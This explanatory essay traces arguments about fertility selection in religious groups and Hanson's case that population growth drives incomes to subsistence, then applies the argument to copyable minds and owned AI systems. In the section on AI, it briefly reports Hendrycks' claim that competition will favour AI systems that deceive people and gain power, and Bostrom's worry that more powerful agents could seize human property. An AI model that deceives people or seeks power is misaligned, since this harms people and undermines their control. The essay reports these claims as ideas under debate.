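Historians of the ancient world mostly reject the Roman half of this comparison. They now think the empire's population was roughly stable and most couples did not limit how many children they had. Some elite families did, mainly by abandoning infants, to avoid dividing an inheritance among too many heirs. A small elite having few children would put little selection pressure on the whole population. Most Romans were also like the English and Icelandic families in whom researchers found almost no link between parents' and children's family sizes.

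France is a better test because its birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, about a hundred years before those of most of western Europe. French families have therefore had roughly three more generations of selection under birth control. By now, this head start would have raised French fertility by 0.9 children per woman at the speed Collins and Page assumed, or by 0.3 at the speed Murphy's surveys imply. The actual gap is close to the lower figure. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat: Bulgaria had EU's highest fertility rate in 2024* puts France at 1.61 children per woman, 0.27 above the EU average.

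This match may well be a coincidence. Bulgaria has the highest rate in the EU, at 1.72, and its fertility started falling about a century after France's. French governments have also spent heavily on families for decades. An inherited advantage should not disappear quickly, yet the French lead was at least 0.45 as recently as 2010, when French fertility was 2.02. The French case does fairly clearly rule out selection at the speed of the Collins and Page model with nothing working against it.

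France also illustrates the retention condition. Small families spread first in the regions where religion was weakening. Religious families kept having more children than secular ones for two centuries, but so many of those children gave up religion that France became one of the more secular countries in Europe.

### The Amish and the Haredim

Two religious groups have so far had large families and kept most of their children in the group. The Amish, Christian communities in North America that restrict modern technology, number about 400,000. The Haredim are ultra-Orthodox Jews, most of whom live in Israel and the United States, and they number roughly 2 million.

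The Amish have five or six children per woman, and 85–90% of their young people stay. Each generation is therefore two to two and a half times as large as the last, far above what premise 2 requires. The Amish population grew from about 5,000 in 1920 to 280,000 in 2013. Retention has also risen, from around 80% in earlier decades. This may be because the people least suited to Amish life leave, so the children of those who stay are more inclined to stay too. Or the outside world may have become less appealing to the Amish.

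Haredi women in Israel have six to seven children on average. Even if a third of the children left the community, the next generation would still be nearly twice the size of the current one. More Haredim now use modern technology and take ordinary jobs than a generation ago, but this has had no clear effect yet on family size or on how many children stay.

Both groups therefore meet the condition, but it is unclear whether they can keep meeting it long enough to matter. The table shows how long 400,000 Amish would take to reach 100 million, assuming 85% retention and 28 years between generations.

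| Children per woman | Growth per generation | Years to reach 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4 times | 170 |
| 5 | 2.0 times | 220 |
| 4 | 1.6 times | 320 |
| 3 | 1.2 times | 800 |
| 2.5 | 1.01 times | 13,000 |

Amish fertility has fallen. Estimates for the Amish and similar groups at the start of the twentieth century range from eight to ten children per woman, and there is evidence that some members now use contraception. If fertility halved again, their growth would almost stop. Farming families have the most children, and land near the existing settlements is increasingly scarce and expensive. The Amish way of life also depends on the tolerance of the majority, which lets Amish children leave school earlier than others. In Israel, many Haredi men study religious texts full time with public support, which other taxpayers can afford only while the Haredim are a minority.

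The Mormons show how quickly such a projection can fail. The sociologist Rodney Stark predicted that there would be 63 million of them by 2080 if they grew by 30% a decade, which was slower than their past growth. Between 2010 and 2020 the church's membership grew by less than 20%. The number of children it added each year fell from 121,000 in 2010 to 94,000 in 2019, and fertility in Utah, where most people are Mormon, has dropped below replacement. Mormons live and work among other Americans much more than the Amish do, so their children are more exposed to the majority's habits.

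Hanson similarly expects world population to fall for a long time, until small groups that are both fertile and insular eventually reverse the decline. They would have plenty of time to do so, since a population of seven billion that halved every two generations would take about 1,600 years to die out. Hanson prefers this outcome to extinction but worries that much of what people value in the present world culture would disappear. He would like that culture to encourage offshoots that keep most of its values while experimenting with marriage and child-rearing.

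Hanson doubts that even this would settle the matter, because he sees low fertility as a symptom of cultural drift, in which norms change more or less at random and too little competition between cultures remains to eliminate the harmful changes. Replacement by the Amish or the Haredim might restore healthier norms, but he expects those norms to drift too, unless the new majority limits change better or preserves more variety. The Amish have kept their families large partly by staying apart from the surrounding society, which they could hardly do if they were most of it.

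## From renewed growth to subsistence incomes, for people and for copied minds

In *Future Fertility* (2009), Hanson argues that if small fertile groups eventually turn population decline into growth, incomes must then fall to subsistence unless someone restricts births. He assumes that people freely choose how many children to have, pay roughly what those children cost, and differ in their inherited inclinations about as much as people do now. Over "a thousand to a million years", he expects selection to produce a large group inclined to double its numbers at least every century. If output doubles more slowly than that, income per head falls until people cannot afford more children.

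Where child mortality is low, a population can double every century with only about 2.6 children per woman, roughly half the Amish figure. Suppose the whole population grows at that rate, output doubles every 200 years, and average income starts at 50 times subsistence. Population then quadruples in the time output doubles, so average income halves every 200 years.

| Years | Population (start = 1) | Output (start = 1) | Income (subsistence = 1) |
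|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 200 | 4 | 2 | 25 |
| 600 | 64 | 8 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,024 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 1,130 | about 2,500 | about 50 | 1 |

Each doubling of initial income delays subsistence by only 200 years, so people who start at 1,000 times subsistence would fall to it in about 2,000 years. The growth rate of output matters far more than initial income. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes Hanson as saying that the world economy doubles roughly every 15 years. At that pace, output would grow a hundredfold each century while population only doubled, and people would keep getting richer.

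### Whether output can keep up

Hanson thinks growth must slow for physical reasons. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), he calculates that even one doubling per century would multiply income by 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, but the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. *This Can't Go On* applies the same reasoning to 2% annual growth. After about 8,200 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy as large as today's world economy. Growth in energy use has a much nearer limit. According to *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), American energy use has grown by 2.9% a year since 1650, and continuing at that rate would make the Earth unbearably hot within a few hundred years, whatever the energy source.

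The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, replied at Econlib (2009) that economics is about value, not matter. He argued that if people accept virtual goods in place of real ones, everyone could preside over a simulated utopia, and he saw no reason why growth in simulations should ever stop. Hanson had once written that he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom. He later said he was estimating the limits from present physics and could not prove them.

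Even with unlimited virtual wealth, people could still live at subsistence, because children need food, space and energy, which virtual goods do not supply. If the population doubled every century, human bodies would contain every atom in the galaxy in under 11,000 years. Population growth therefore has to stop eventually, and the disagreement is about whether people will stop it by choice or because they cannot afford more children.

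We can infer little from this about the next few centuries. In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a historian objects that Malthusian arguments assume infinite time, when the farming societies that Malthus took to be permanent were a brief phase of human history. Hanson's argument survives this objection if it concerns the next ten thousand years. But he has also written, counting robots among humanity's descendants, that average consumption will "probably within a few centuries" be far below today's. Human births alone could hardly bring most people to subsistence that fast. Hanson estimates that average income is now 20 times subsistence. Even if output stopped growing today, a population doubling every century would take more than 400 years to bring that average down to subsistence.

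### More people and more ideas

In Cato Unbound's *The Ultimate Resource* (2011), the economic historian Gregory Clark writes that more people make land, minerals and fuel scarcer, but also make large-scale production cheaper and include more inventors. He argues that which effect is larger depends on the share of national income that goes to owners of land and minerals. Before 1800 that share was 20–25%, and population had a large effect on living standards. Plague cut England's population from 5 million in 1347 to 2 million by 1450, and living standards nearly tripled. By 2011 the share was below 5%.

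By a rough calculation, doubling the population lowers income per head by 16% if land's share of income is 25%, and by about 3% if it is 5%. This assumes that land's share stays constant and that all other inputs grow in step with population. A few years of ordinary technical progress would make up for a 3% loss. The calculation may be too optimistic, though, since Clark reports that English living standards halved when the population doubled between 1540 and 1620.

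Caplan answered in Cato Unbound's *Want to Bet?* that new ideas are the main source of growth and that more people produce more of them. He offered to bet that average world income would not be lower in 2020, 2030 or 2050 than in 2011. He would have won the 2020 bet, but Clark had not predicted a fall. According to a note to Clark's essay, he expected scarcity to slow income growth, not reduce incomes.

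In *On Clark And Caplan*, Hanson agreed with Caplan that an additional child currently helps other people on balance, and with Clark that scarcity will outweigh that benefit in the long run. Standard growth models support Caplan as long as there is more to discover. In the models that Restrepo (2025) builds on in *We Won't be Missed*, technological progress depends on population growth, so a growing population would become richer. Premise 4 therefore requires discovery to run out, or at least become very slow. Hanson expects this, and it seems likely eventually, but nobody can say when.

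### Ways to avoid subsistence

In *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* (2009), the computer engineer Wei Dai lists six ways average incomes could stay well above subsistence. One is unlimited growth. Another is regular disasters that, like the plague in England, kill enough people to leave the survivors better off.

A third possibility is that ideas keep diverting people from having children. Hanson asked why having children could not be a good way to spread ideas, and the example of the Amish suggests that it can be. Dai also proposed that countries that spend too much on raising people and too little on machines would lose power to their rivals. Hanson told him to learn more growth theory but did not explain the mistake. One problem with the proposal is that a country competing for power would probably put any surplus into more machines rather than its citizens' comfort.

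Countries with strong enough defences could limit their own populations and keep others out. Hanson accepted that this might keep their incomes high, but his prediction is about the median person in the world, who could still be poor if other countries set no limits.

Global coordination is the most direct solution, and Hanson allows for it: he expects subsistence "unless strong central controls prevent it". The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a self-enforcing moral code. Without one, a country that gave up productivity for a better life would fall behind countries that did not. One commenter on Dai's list compares such control to the human body,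 where chemical signals make healthy cells stop dividing and the immune system kills most of the cells that don't respond.

According to a summary in Cato Unbound, the historian Matthew Connelly reviewed past population policies and found them full of coercion and mostly ineffective. But a limit on human births would not have to work perfectly from the start. If one person in 1,000 escaped it and this group doubled every century while everyone else's numbers stayed constant, the group would take about 1,000 years to catch up with the rest, so a government would have many generations to notice.

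### Whether subsistence would be bad

Caplan accepts Hanson's conclusion for flesh-and-blood people but thinks it sounds worse than it is. In *Good News About Subsistence*, he points out that a family can protect itself by having fewer children and leaving them land or other assets that gain value as population grows. Such families would be a shrinking share of the population, but they would not die out as long as they had enough children to replace themselves. This protection lasts only if the heirs also choose small families, generation after generation, because any branch with six children per couple soon divides its fortune into very small parts.

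He also argues that subsistence doesn't have to mean misery. The average person could afford to raise only two children, but art, science and entertainment might be very cheap, and anyone willing to have one fewer child could live lavishly. Most people would be poor because they cared more about children than people do today.

Hanson goes further and thinks such a future would "mostly be a good thing". That judgment depends on how one adds up the value of lives. In the worked example, about 2,500 times as many people live on a fiftieth of the income. If each of their lives were worth a hundredth of a present one, the total value would be 25 times larger. Someone who cares about the average would consider the same outcome a catastrophe, and if life at subsistence were worse than no life at all, the larger population would make things worse on either view. Hanson expects people at subsistence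 to be basically happy. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written about 15 years later, he admits he had not thought much about how painful the return to such a world might be.

### Minds that can be copied

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) had already applied this reasoning to minds in computers. He imagines that researchers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it, which he calls an upload. An upload deciding whether to make a copy is much like a parent deciding whether to have a child. He thought selection on human fertility was too slow to matter soon, since economic growth could outpace births for a long time. Copying would remove the delay, because a new copy is an adult who already knows a trade.

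The comparison with human families changes again if a company owns the minds and decides how many to run.

| | Human families | Uploads free to copy themselves | AI systems run by owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to double | A century at 2.6 children per woman | Possibly days, given enough hardware | Possibly days, given enough hardware |
| Inheritance | Children resemble their parents only weakly in family size | Almost exact, including skills and memories | Almost exact until the owner changes the system |
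| Cost of a new one | About two decades of care and schooling | Hardware and energy, which the copy can repay from wages | Hardware and energy, which the owner recovers from sales |
| Who decides | Parents | The upload and its lenders | The owner |
| What spreads | Wanting children | Willingness to work for little and reinvest | Whatever developers and customers choose |

Unrestricted copying lowers wages even if every mind has the same preferences. Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more lawyers like her. If a copy could earn enough to find life worth living, she might agree to make one, and the copy could borrow the money for its hardware. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until wages no longer cover the loan and a minimum standard of living.

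Suppose a copy at first earns 20 times what it costs to run, and wages fall with the cube root of the number of workers. With *N* times as many workers, the wage is 20 / ∛*N* times the running cost. Copying stops being profitable when ∛*N* reaches 20, which means 8,000 times as many workers. That takes about 13 doublings, or about three months at one doubling a week. The human population in the earlier example would need 1,300 years to grow as much.

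The cube root comes from a standard equation in which labour receives two-thirds of income and capital is fixed. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) uses an equation of this type with humans and AI as separate inputs. It concludes that human wages drop to zero as firms replace people, but in its equation each remaining worker earns more as the number of human workers falls. For human wages to fall, the equation would have to treat AI as a substitute for people.

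Human births do not respond to wages in this way, because parents pay for their children but rarely collect the children's earnings, whereas a lender who finances a copy does collect the copy's earnings. Subsistence incomes therefore require selection for larger families among humans, but for copies they require only that lenders seek profit.

Control over copying may not prevent a large fall in wages. *Bryan Caplan on the economics of Star Trek replicators* quotes Caplan's answer to an exam question about a company with a patent on a perfect substitute for human labour: the company would limit production to keep the price above cost. In the cube-root example, a single owner of all the copies would make the most profit with about 2,370 times as many workers, which would lower the wage from 20 times the running cost to 1.5 times.

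Restrepo reaches a more hopeful result for human workers. In his model, computers can eventually do every kind of work, and a person's wage settles at the value of the computing power needed to replace them. On average this is more than people earned before, although labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Wages hold up because the model has no land or other fixed input, so additional computing power never becomes less valuable. In the cube-root example, by contrast, capital is fixed, so each additional worker adds less output than the one before. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the wages of replaceable workers equal the price of AI while firms are still switching to it, so these workers earn less as AI gets cheaper.

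### Which minds get copied

Selection determines whose copies fill the jobs. Suppose some uploads will work for the bare running cost and others insist on twice that. In the cube-root example, those who insist on more stop copying themselves once the workforce has grown 1,000-fold. The others continue until it has grown 8,000-fold, so their copies hold at least seven-eighths of the jobs. Hanson expects lenders to speed this up by seeking capable people with extreme and flexible values, who are the most likely to repay.

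He expects selection to favour uploads who invest carefully over those who make copies just because they like having them. The latter would multiply at first but waste money and lose out. The winners would give up any pleasure that did not make them more productive. They would also worry less about death, since a copy that fails loses only its experiences since the last copying. Because raising a child costs far more than copying a trained adult, they would also lose the desire for children, which selection favours in human families.

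Bostrom fears that this process could eliminate most of what makes life worthwhile. Selection might favour endless dull work, or uploads might hand over so many mental functions to specialised programs that nobody conscious remained. Exact copying could prevent random mutations, but he thinks this would not help much, because some people alive today would copy themselves without limit if they could, and give up leisure to do so. He sees no good reason to be confident of a better future, though he does not claim that this one is the likely outcome.

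A limit on copying would have to work much faster than a limit on births. If a group making up 0.1% of the population escaped a global limit and doubled every three days, it would be as large as everyone else combined after ten doublings, or one month. Bostrom points out that guaranteeing every upload a minimum income while leaving copying unrestricted would soon bankrupt any government. Even settling space at the speed of light would not help, because the population would grow exponentially while the resources within reach grew only with roughly the square of time.

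The analogy with families is much weaker for AI systems that companies own. Hanson's scenario assumes that brain scanning arrives before human-level AI, and he wrote that many of its consequences might no longer apply once such AI existed. AI systems now do much skilled work, and nobody has uploaded a human brain. The number of copies of an AI system depends on what its owner can earn from them, much as the number of dairy cows depends on demand for milk. The system's own wish for copies, if it has one, need not matter.

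Selection can still shape AI systems. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armies will spread systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls any trait selfish if it expands AI's influence at human expense, even if the system doesn't intend this. A program that puts people out of work counts as selfish on this definition, which makes the claim easier to defend but less alarming. The parallel with human fertility would be close only if AI systems controlled enough money and hardware to pay for their own copies.

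### Simon for people, Malthus for robots

Caplan and Hanson agree on more than their language suggests. In *What the Future Holds* (2011), Caplan sums up their shared view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to the economist Julian Simon, who argued that population growth makes people richer. In this view, cheap intelligent machines would push wages down to subsistence for both humans and robots, but humans would also own land, capital and the robots themselves.

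In the cube-root example, output and income from capital both grow 400-fold when the workforce grows 8,000-fold. Someone whose income from capital was 1% of their wage would then receive four times their old wage from it. Someone with no property would earn only the running cost of a copy, a twentieth of the old wage, which might not pay for food. Matthew Yglesias replied in ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* that the slogan means plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, and that the capital should be shared out. Caplan answered in *Robots of the Future* that expropriation could start a civil war, and that in such a rich world a little charity would make everyone wealthy.

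Both answers assume humans keep control of the property. Hanson thinks they could if uploads lived and worked among them, since groups that depend on the same institutions rarely revolt against each other. He advises against treating uploads as slaves or taxing them especially heavily. Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016) about Hanson's later book on uploads, says robots would dominate humans no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders. But shareholders rely on courts and police, and in this scenario robots would do most of that work too. Bostrom doubts that less productive owners could keep their property indefinitely, because more powerful agents could seize it or get the laws changed.

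The slogan also leaves open whether "Malthus for robots" would be bad for anyone. Caplan says a machine without a mind doesn't consume wages, just as his toaster doesn't eat bread. If the machines have experiences, nearly all the poor in this future would be robots, and Yglesias would expect them to revolt.

Even secure property rights would not permanently protect human owners from the effects of population growth. Hanson suggests in *The Age of Em* that an economy run by uploads might double every few weeks, far faster than any family could grow, so the owners' heirs would stay rich while such growth lasted. Once it slowed to less than one doubling per century, each heir's share would shrink if the human population still doubled every century.
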